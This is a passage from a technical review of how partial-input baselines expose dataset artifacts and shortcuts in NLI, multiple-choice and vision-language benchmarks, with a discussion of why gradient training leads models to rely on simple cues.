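| 40,000 | 14,400 (36%) | 0.11 | 11.3 |

Mutual information ranks the rare word first, although three out of four appearances could easily be luck, while the z-statistic ranks the common word first, although it shifts the odds only slightly. The z formula is also unreliable for a word with so few appearances, because it assumes a large n. It is best to use z to decide whether there is a cue and the share of labels to see how strong it is.

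Testing thousands of words will turn up some high values by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI. To keep the risk of any false alarm to at most 1%, they divided 0.01 by 28,000, which means a word needs a z of about 5 to pass. A very large number of words passed, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. The test also assumes that a word's appearances are independent. If one worker reuses a favourite phrase a hundred times, z will overstate the evidence.

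Another common measure, local mutual information, multiplies pointwise mutual information by how often the word and the label occur together. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* used it to rank SNLI's two-word cues for contradiction. "In the" came first, although only 42% of its 33,127 appearances were in contradictions. "Nobody is" came sixth, although 100% of its 1,784 appearances were. Using the logarithm of the count instead moved "nobody is" to first place and removed "in the" from the top 15. On the same counts, z would be about 60 for "nobody is" and a little over 30 for "in the".

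### Is every such correlation an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues pair their test with a strong claim. They argue that all language understanding tasks are competency problems, meaning tasks in which no single feature, such as one word, should carry any information about the label. In their example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and judges the sentence as a whole. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how people write reviews, and a test of understanding has to control for it.

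They concede that a program built only to sort reviews should use the word, so whether the correlation is a defect depends on what the dataset is for. Their claim is easier to accept for paired inputs, since the task defines the label as a relation between the parts. But the sentient experts in SPR show that even there, one part can be informative for reasons unrelated to careless data collection. Someone still has to read the examples to see where a correlation found by the z-statistic came from.

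They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a writer who thinks of a negative example containing "amazing" discards it with probability r. For every two examples with "amazing" that the writer thinks of, one positive and, on average, 1 − r negatives are kept. The share of positives among the kept examples is therefore 1 / (2 − r). Discarding one in ten negatives (r = 0.1) gives a share of 52.6%, however large the dataset grows. But z grows with the number of times the word appears. It is about 1 at 400 appearances, too small to notice, and 10.5 at 40,000.

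Small cues like these can affect full-input models. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI, gave it a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. The same words might therefore have less influence inside a sentence.

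### Scoring single items

A word list describes the dataset as a whole. To see which items a partial input gives away, Ethayarajh and colleagues use pointwise V-information (PVI), a per-item version of the usable information they measure for whole datasets. It requires fine-tuning the same pretrained model twice, that is, training it further on the task's own examples. One copy, g, trains on the labels with an empty string as input, so it learns only how common each label is. The other, g′, trains on the real input x. For a held-out item with the correct label y,

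PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

For a hypothesis-only baseline, x is the hypothesis. With three equally common labels, g gives the correct one a probability of 1/3, so the first term is 1.58. If g′ gives the correct label 0.9 after reading the hypothesis, PVI is 1.58 − 0.15 = 1.43 bits, and the model can nearly determine the label from the hypothesis alone. If g′ gives it 0.1, PVI is 1.58 − 3.32 = −1.74 bits, and the hypothesis has led the model to favor a wrong label. The average PVI over all held-out items is the usable information in the hypothesis.

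With BERT as the model, the averages on SNLI, in bits, were:

| Correct label | Both sentences | Both, words in random order | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Neutral | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Contradiction | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

The hypothesis alone provided just under half of what the pair did, and the premise alone provided nothing, as expected from SNLI's design. Shuffling the words had surprisingly little effect. It removes word order but keeps each premise with its hypothesis, so it tests something different from shuffling premises between items.

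PVI depends on probabilities, which makes it sensitive to overtraining. Over ten passes through the training data, usable information fell to its lowest point while accuracy dropped only slightly, because the models became less sure of correct labels long before they began to choose wrong ones. Training should therefore stop early. A low PVI can also have more than one cause, and some of the lowest-scoring items in SNLI were mislabelled.

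Different models ranked SNLI's items similarly, with correlations above 0.8. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment with less usable information, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. When the cues are weak, items that are easy for one baseline may therefore not be easy for another.

### Training on the test set

Most tests for vision-language models have no training split, so the usual baseline is to prompt an existing model without the image. The score depends partly on whether the prompt asks for a guess. Because this zero-shot score reflects only what the model can already answer without training on the task, it can miss patterns that are specific to the test and easy to learn.

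Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fill this gap with cross-validation in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They divide the test into five random folds and fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of them. The model then answers the questions in the fifth. They repeat this for each fold, so that every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option, and for numerical ones it gives partial credit for close answers. Subtracting the same model's zero-shot score leaves the gain from training on the test's own text.

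Their paper first appeared in November 2025, but its numbers have since changed, and the figures below come from a later revision. The project's web page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, advertises "+30% blind gains", which is more than any gain in the revised results.

| Test | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
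| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about the layout of rooms in videos, CV-Bench asks about objects in images, and both generate their questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Its dishwashers are about 90 cm in their longest dimension and vary by only 3.4 cm, so a model that has learned the average can estimate their size without the video. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of its 42. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* reports that scores on VSI-Bench depend strongly on the type of object and the value of the correct answer, and that correcting for such factors substantially changes the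 models' ranking.

MMStar served as a control because its builders had chosen items that need the image. Qwen2-7B scored close to 25% zero-shot on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the zero-shot test couldn't distinguish them. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar. The method therefore doesn't find a large shortcut in every benchmark, though even a carefully filtered one will apparently show a gain of about five points.

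MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge across many subjects, showed the opposite pattern. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the other folds, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models succeed on MMMU without images mostly because of what they learned in pretraining. However, Qwen2-7B's gain from the other folds depends on the scoring rule. The gain is −0.7 when scoring averages probabilities, but +5.4, about the same as on MMStar, when scoring counts the model's top choice as right or wrong.

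The method is useful even though no honest developer trains on test answers, because a developer may well train on data from the same templates. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, from different scenes, and fine-tuned a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the apparent progress did not depend on vision. When a separate training split like this one exists, training on it reveals the cues that the collection process creates. Cross-validation can also find chance patterns in the particular test set.

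Two kinds of leak can inflate a cross-validated score. First, when several questions concern the same scene, random folds let the learner carry answers from training questions to held-out ones. Keeping each scene within one fold reduced the gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, but it cut the score of a second learner, a random forest with hand-made features such as an object's average size, from 43.0 to 38.8. Second, hand-made features can contain the held-out answer by mistake. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling the held-out fold's labels, which should not change its features.

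### Pruning against random removal

Each question's cross-validated score can guide repairs. Brown and colleagues propose deleting a batch of the questions that the learner answers best, rerunning the diagnosis on the rest, and repeating. The repetition matters because deleting items can create new cues, as in SNLI's hard subset.

They judge the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. Deleting the questions that a blind learner answers well will almost inevitably lower blind scores, and the gap can also shift by chance when a test shrinks, so they compare each pruned set with sets from which the same number of questions were deleted at random. The table gives the gap for the video model they had fine-tuned on template questions. On the full VSI-Bench, that gap was 12.4 points.

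| Pruning method | Questions deleted | Gap after pruning | Gap after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written filters for each question type | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automatic, within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

The hand-written filters, which removed questions with typical or frequent answers, did best. They lowered the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7. But the gap between the two scores widened by more than four points for only two of the seven models, the two with the highest initial blind scores. For the other five, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2. Pruning seems to matter mainly for models that have already learned the cues.

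Deleting the 100 most suspicious questions from MMMU raised another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Across 1,000 random deletions of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the targeted deletion had no detectable effect, though the rise on its own would have looked like a small success.

Pruning also changed the mix of questions in VSI-Bench. The filters deleted 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues release the pruned version as a separate test. The choice of learner also affects which questions are removed. Of 200 questions removed using the language model's ranking, only 68 were among the 1,000 removed using the random forest's ranking, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the diagnosis on the version they released, but they advise doing so before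 publishing a refined benchmark, with each scene kept in one fold.

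## What the baseline's score says about the dataset

Some shortcuts need both parts of the input, so a partial-input baseline can score near the majority baseline even when the dataset contains shortcuts. A score far above the majority baseline doesn't necessarily mean the dataset is flawed either, because answering from one part may require the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

### Shortcuts that need both parts

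Suppose every premise contains either "red" or "blue" and every hypothesis contains either "cat" or "dog", with all four combinations equally common. The label follows an exclusive-or rule, with "yes" for "red" with "cat" and "blue" with "dog", and "no" for the other two combinations. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so a baseline that sees only one part scores 50%. A model that sees both parts can score 100% by memorizing the labels of the four combinations, without understanding either sentence.

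In the chain rule, I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B), the first term is zero here and the second is one bit. The second term therefore includes information that trivial rules about the pair can capture, as well as information that requires comparing the sentences. A hypothesis-only baseline estimates only the first term.

Feng and colleagues built a version with the three SNLI labels. They put one of three code words in the premise (A, C or E) and one of three in the hypothesis (B, D or F):

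| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word gives no information about the label, but both together determine it. In the strictest version, the dataset consists of only these nine pairs, and a partial-input baseline can't beat chance on it, even though a full-input model can label every pair correctly.

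No annotator would leave a code like this by accident, so Feng and colleagues also looked for two-part shortcuts in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT classifier scored 70.1%. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the whole premise. The gain of 4.5 points is equal to 15% of the hard subset, the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

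In one of those items, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model answered "entailment". With the word "camera" added, the model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because the training data had items that paired a premise about children smiling at a camera with a hypothesis that they were crying.

Feng and colleagues call the extra noun an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That is fair for "camera" but less so for their other example, in which the noun "train" helps the model accept "A boy is playing with toys". A toy train is reasonable evidence for that sentence, so the 15% probably mixes artifacts with ordinary, weak evidence. The result still shows that a model can solve some "hard" items without most of the premise.

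A low score can also come from a weak learner, as it probably did on DPR. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression classifier with six surface features of a text, such as length, negations and hedging words. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 by chance). It reached only 0.591 on SNLI, although stronger hypothesis-only models find a large cue there. Namjoo and colleagues say that a low score from their method limits only how much those six features can reveal, and doesn't show that the dataset is free of cues.

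### Choosing an answer without the question

Multiple-choice tests give the best evidence that a high score can have several causes. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran choices-only baselines with four language models on ARC (school science), MMLU (57 mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description of an everyday situation continues). With a few solved examples in the prompt, the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

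LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is the only one of the three datasets in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style between the two is a likely cause of that score. The researchers tested three explanations for the rest.

**Memorization.** A model may have seen the test during training. Researchers checked for this by keeping the question but making all four options identical, leaving them blank or removing them, and still asking for the letter of the right answer. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and accuracy on these prompts beat the majority baseline only once, by a small margin. But this check would miss a model that had memorized the text of the right answer and not its letter, and such a model could still recognize that text among the options.

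An option may look right by itself or only in comparison with the others. The researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false, then scored the judgments. A model got half a point if it marked two options true and one of them was correct, and a quarter point, as for a guess, if it marked none true. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were using relations among the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison scored higher with single options.

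A model may infer the question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this two-step method scored about as well as the choices-only prompt. They then read 50 ARC cases in which LLaMA had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 42% of those 43, the invented question had the same meaning as the original.

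LLaMA's ability to guess the missing question didn't account for its whole score. A person answered the questions LLaMA had invented. When an invented question fitted the options but differed from the original, the person chose the original question's correct option only 29.3% of the time, little better than the 25% expected by chance. Balepur and colleagues concluded that surface cues could explain the rest of the score.

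### What reasoning traces add

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can use that reasoning as further evidence. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level test. All 12 scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

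If choices-only success came from elaborate inference, more reasoning should help a lot. Reasoning improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 (27 in the paper's introduction) when the models also saw the question. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning much longer but improved its choices-only score only slightly. Models may therefore find the answer in much the same way whether or not they write out their reasoning.

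One researcher read 180 choices-only reasoning traces from three models on ARC, some correct and some not, and sorted them by strategy. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of them and agreed in 93% of cases.

| Strategy | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | One option states something generally true, such as that living things need energy |
| Eliminating | Some options are false, such as one in which spiders eat grass |
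| Finding patterns | Three of the four options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The options suggest a question about how to make results reliable |
| Shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number, so it is probably right |

The first four use knowledge or reasoning that a science test might reasonably reward, and only the last is a plain shortcut. On ARC, traces with a shallow cue were more often wrong than right. When a model inferred a question and chose the right option, the inferred question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose the wrong option, the inferred question matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

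These results depend on whether a trace describes how the model actually chose, which the researchers checked in three ways. Models usually gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked. And when the researchers tampered with the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer, the three models always either changed their answer or mentioned the tampering.

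None of the three checks is conclusive. A model could choose an option because of its style and then write a sensible argument for it, and the trace would still match the answer. A duplicated option is also far easier to notice and mention than a slight difference in wording. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as "soft evidence" and say they can't guarantee that the traces are faithful. They also note that other prompts might give higher choices-only scores, and that they can't rule out leaked test questions.

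A trace is more useful when it suggests an experiment. In one ARC question, the options for the object that best demonstrates an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine, reasoning in its trace that everything else belonged in a kitchen. The researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also a correct answer, and the model switched to the glass bottle. That switch is evidence of a cue in the options, whether or not the trace was faithful. However, this is only one question, and the researchers didn't test the method on a whole benchmark.

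### Inference or memory?

A model that reconstructs a hidden question may have worked it out or may have seen it before. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of 12 language models reconstructed about 25% of medical test questions from their four options. The paper treats this as a sign that models already know the benchmarks, and notes that models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on multiple choice. But a model that knows more medicine should do better at both tasks, so the correlation fits either explanation.

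In 2025, Balepur and colleagues examined inferred questions and found that none exactly matched the original wording. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but not against a looser memory. A better check is to test the model on questions that appeared after its training data ended. If choices-only accuracy stays high on those, memory of the test can't be the reason.

Even then, the score may not reveal a flaw. Eliminating a false statement about spiders is a fair way to show knowledge of biology, so a choices-only score that comes from such steps doesn't make ARC a bad test of science. It would make ARC a bad test of whether a model reads the question. The kitchen shortcut is a flaw for either purpose. (How far models lean on the options when they can also see the question is a separate matter.)

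### Guessable safety tests

The direction of the error matters when a test informs a judgment about safety. Guessing makes a model look more truthful on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and more dangerous on WMDP, which tests knowledge related to dangerous weapons.

TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones. Its developers had written the answers as references for grading free responses, and many were deliberate paraphrases of each other. Two options that mean the same thing can't both be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can rule both out without seeing the question. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. The rules they built scored about two thirds.

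The developers responded with a new version that has one right and one wrong answer per question. In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), they argue that models hadn't made much use of the old cue, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version, where the cue is absent. This is weak evidence. Guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six, so a model that had used the cue a little could easily have improved too.

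The new version has its own cues. The six-feature classifier of Namjoo and colleagues correctly labelled 68.9% of the dataset's answers as true or false without seeing the questions. It could do this because 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, according to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*. Namjoo and colleagues also cite work in which a small language model, fine-tuned on the options alone, reached 83%.

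Many true answers in TruthfulQA contain negation, partly because the truthful reply to a question about a misconception is often "no". A model that denies most things will therefore score well whether or not it knows the facts. To test how much this matters for truth classifiers, Namjoo and colleagues trained nine on TruthfulQA's answers, each using the internal representations of a different language or text-embedding model. They then wrote 131 new answer pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. Five of the nine classifiers chose the true answer less than half the time. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B chose it in only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% of 131 pairs with natural wording.

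*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied whether removing certain biology texts from a model's training data keeps it from learning hazardous knowledge. It found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, which has four options per question. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff about three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

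All three models guessed the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions (1,273 / 64). O'Brien and colleagues set these questions aside and compared a model trained on unfiltered data with one trained on data from the weaker of their two filters.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
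| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered model scores 16 points above chance on the full test and 9 points above chance on the remaining questions. Someone who looked only at the full test would overestimate how much hazardous knowledge survived the filter.

But the guessable questions still test some knowledge of biology. Filtering out biology texts lowered the score on them by 16.5 points, compared with 9.3 points on the others. If models answered them purely by length or style, the filtering should have made little difference. Some were probably guessable because a model that knows biology can recognize the true statement among the options. Deleting the guessable questions therefore removes some valid questions along with those that reward the shortcut.

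O'Brien and colleagues also used a version that doesn't show the options together. They gave the model the question and compared the length-adjusted probabilities it assigned to each answer separately. Filtered models scored at about chance on this version. Withholding the options can also change comparisons between models. In *From Small to Large*, the gap between smaller models and their larger counterparts grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the models answered medical questions without options.

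### From a score to the next check

The same score can call for different next steps, depending on which learner produced it and how well models do with the full input. When the question is hidden, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has a model answer from the options and guess the missing question. A second model then judges whether the guess means the same as the original or at least requires the same knowledge.

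| Partial-input score | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Near the majority baseline, with a simple learner or few examples | No cue, or a learner too weak to find it | Try a stronger learner and more data, and confirm that it can do the task with the full input |
| Near the majority baseline, with several strong learners | No cue in that part, or a shortcut that needs both parts | Run the baseline on the other part, then add one word or simple feature from the hidden part |
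| High with a few surface features | Length, negation or another habit of style | Inspect the feature weights, then test on items in which the style points to the wrong label |
| Near chance when prompted, high after training on similar items | Patterns from templates or answer frequencies | Look at the most common answers for each type of question |
| High when prompted, without training on the test | Knowledge, an inferred question, memorized items or subtle style | Compare guessed questions with the originals, use items newer than the model, and edit suspicious options |
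| Close to the full-input score | The hidden part adds little, or the full-input model can't use it | Repeat with a stronger full-input model, and let it reason before answering |
| High, but far below the full-input score | One part has a cue, and the other adds information or a further shortcut | Change the other part so that the correct label changes, and see whether the full-input model follows |

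## Why training can teach a model to ignore the other part

Training changes a model only in response to its errors, and a model that has learned a strong cue makes few errors. A model trained on SNLI may therefore keep using only the hypothesis, even though a model that compares the two sentences can fit the labels better.

### How a cue uses up the training signal

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Each training step changes the weights slightly, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction and size of each weight's change. An example's gradient is proportional to the gap between p and 1. This gap is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but only 0.05 if a cue has already raised p to 0.95, so the example then changes the weights only a tenth as much.

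The invented dataset in which "not" appears in 95% of contradictions and 5% of the other items shows the effect. Suppose a logistic regression model has two features. The cue c is +1 if the hypothesis contains "not" and −1 otherwise. The relation r is positive if the sentences contradict each other and negative if they don't, so it is always right. The model computes

p(contradiction) = σ(w_c · c + w_r · r), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

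A network can easily detect one word, but it has to learn to compare two sentences. To represent this difference, r is ±0.1 instead of ±1. Both weights start at zero, and each example pushes w_r upward by 0.1 times that example's gap.

| Examples | Number | Gap at the start | Gap with the cue learned | Total push on w_r at the start | Total push with the cue learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | 950 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 47.5 | 4.75 |
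| Cue is wrong | 50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 50 | 9.5 |

At the start, the push on the cue's weight is (950 − 50)/2 = 450, nine times the push on w_r, so the model learns the cue first. Once the cue is learned, the push on w_r is down by about four fifths. Half of what remains comes from the 50 exceptions, each of which pushes w_r 19 times as hard as an ordinary example. Without exceptions, the cue's weight would keep growing and the push on w_r would shrink toward zero.

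The relation does eventually outweigh the cue in this model, because nothing else can correct the exceptions. With a step size of 1 and the loss averaged over all examples, the model needs about 14 steps to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 when the cue is right, but roughly 2,400 to start labelling the exceptions correctly. Accuracy stays at 95% for nearly all of that time, so a developer who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would keep a model that relies on one word.

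The same arithmetic applies when a reward model can rank two responses without the prompt, or when a robot's camera view nearly determines its instruction. This is also why product-of-experts training shifts more of the training signal to examples a model can't get right from the cue alone.

### Exceptions that the model memorizes

A model learns the relation from exceptions only if it can't fit them in some other way. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear model much like the one above. One feature always gave the label, and a shortcut ten times as large agreed with the label in 90% of cases. They added 298 noise features and trained on 1,000 examples.

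The model labelled every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model had fit the exceptions to the shortcut by using noise that was nearly unique to each one, which didn't help with new data. It was right on about 90% of new examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% of new exceptions.

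Puli and colleagues also proved that training can end in this state, not just pass through it slowly. When a linear model can separate the labels perfectly, gradient descent moves toward the smallest weights that keep every example at least a fixed distance from the boundary. If exceptions to the shortcut make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features, those weights depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. This is because a large shortcut needs only a small weight, and small weights on the noise features can correct the exceptions.

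The proof covers linear models, but the researchers saw the same dependence in neural networks they trained. In an inference dataset, rare names or odd phrases could serve as the fingerprints.

### What networks learn first

The two-feature model assumes that the cue is easier to learn. Researchers studying simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules, have examined the extent to which networks leave harder features unused. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature.

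One study trained networks on images that each stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either part was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit. Replacing it with a random digit lowered their accuracy to chance, while replacing the photograph had no effect. Ignoring the photograph didn't reduce accuracy here. But in the study's synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it could reach only 95% accuracy and the others could reach 100%.

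Shah and colleagues proved simplicity bias only for networks with one hidden layer on a synthetic dataset, and they conjecture that it holds more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that demonstrations of the bias use partly synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition. The paper gives a rigorous definition, but also only for networks with one hidden layer.

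The main theorem in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that when two linked features differ in strength, strengthening the stronger one lowers the fully trained model's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two labels, a weak link between the features, a small penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its weights. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

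The paper's experiments drop some of these assumptions. In one, a network classified photographs of celebrities as blond or dark-haired. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, so gender was a strong cue. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the group the network classified worst. The researchers then penalized large output scores, which keeps the model from becoming so confident that the gap between its prediction and the label closes. With the same training data, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%. This supports the gradient account, but the researchers had tuned four settings of the penalty for this task.

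Another experiment, with colored digits, is weaker evidence of a bias toward simple features. Accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% on a test where color usually pointed to the wrong label. But a quarter of the labels were wrong by design, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while color predicted 80% to 90% of the training labels. Color's greater accuracy in training can explain why the model followed it, even without such a bias.

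### Sources that a network learns at different speeds

When the parts of an input come from different modalities, such as images and sound, a network may learn faster from one than from another. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed that the network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. They tested this idea, which they call the greedy learner hypothesis, by experiment but did not prove it.

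The researchers measured the share of a network's accuracy that disappears when it loses one source. A network that recognized hand gestures from color and depth video lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth video and 1% without the color video. When the researchers trained networks on two copies of the same source, neither copy had an advantage on average, so the imbalance seems to come from differences between sources. Speeding up learning from the slower source during training reduced the average imbalance on gestures only from about 0.4 to 0.3.

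Neglecting a source doesn't always reduce accuracy much. On gestures, networks trained in the ordinary way on both sources scored 79.8%, compared with 77.6% for the best single source. The large failure came on a synthetic dataset that paired a gray digit with a colored one. Color predicted the digit in training but much less well afterward, and networks with both images scored 45.3%, compared with 99.1% for the gray image alone. Part of that loss came from the network's design, which averaged the answers of a gray branch and a color branch, so an error in the color branch could make the final answer wrong even when the gray branch was right.

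Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, can be analyzed exactly. When they learn from two sources together, they may use only one of them for a phase of training. This phase lasts longer if the network combines the sources in a later layer. In a network with more weights than the data require, a long phase can leave a permanent bias toward that source. These results extend to nonlinear networks only in certain settings.

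Neither account fits premise-hypothesis pairs very well. Wu and colleagues assume that each source predicts the label by itself, but an SNLI premise alone predicts almost nothing. A linear network can only add up the evidence from its two sources, so it can't represent an exclusive-or rule. A relation between the two inputs is plausibly even harder to learn than a second independent source, but these results don't establish that.

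It is also uncertain how much of this theory applies to large models. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that conclusions from wide, shallow networks do not transfer to the deep networks people use in practice. In its experiments, early training affected how well networks combined sources even though the sources were equally informative views of the same scene. Its analysis suggests that adding vision or sound to a model pretrained on text produces representations that miss information found only in the combination. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) instead attributes the loss of a source to neurons that mix features from several sources where the network joins them, together with a bias toward simple representations.

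Large models favor some sources over others. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tested two models that accept text, images and sound, and found that a simple classifier could generally detect such a preference from their early layers. The preference therefore starts to form before the model produces its answer. But examining a finished model can't show whether gradient starvation caused it.

### What pretrained models learn from exceptions

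A pretrained model begins with some ability to compare sentences, which should make the exceptions more useful. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this with word overlap, a cue that depends on both sentences. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that shares most of its words with the premise is usually entailed. Only 727 of the 393,000 training examples had a hypothesis that was not entailed even though all its words appeared in the premise.

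They tested the models on HANS, a dataset in which overlap is often misleading. One example pairs the premise "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" with the hypothesis "The manager saw the tourists."

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

To find out where the improvement came from, Tu and colleagues removed a growing share of the training data, starting with the non-entailed examples that had the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples didn't have this effect. So pretraining had enabled the models to generalize from the few examples that contradicted the cue, but not to resist the cue without them. In terms of the two-feature model, pretraining may increase r,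 so that the pretrained model learns the relation from the exceptions before it memorizes them.

The timing also fits the gradient explanation. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

A few hundred training examples that contradict a shortcut are not always enough to stop a model from learning it. One paraphrase dataset had 247 training pairs with the same words but different meanings. Pretrained models still scored only 36% to 43% on a test of pairs with high word overlap, where swapping two words often changed the meaning. Even with nearly 12,000 training examples of that kind, they struggled to reach 90%.

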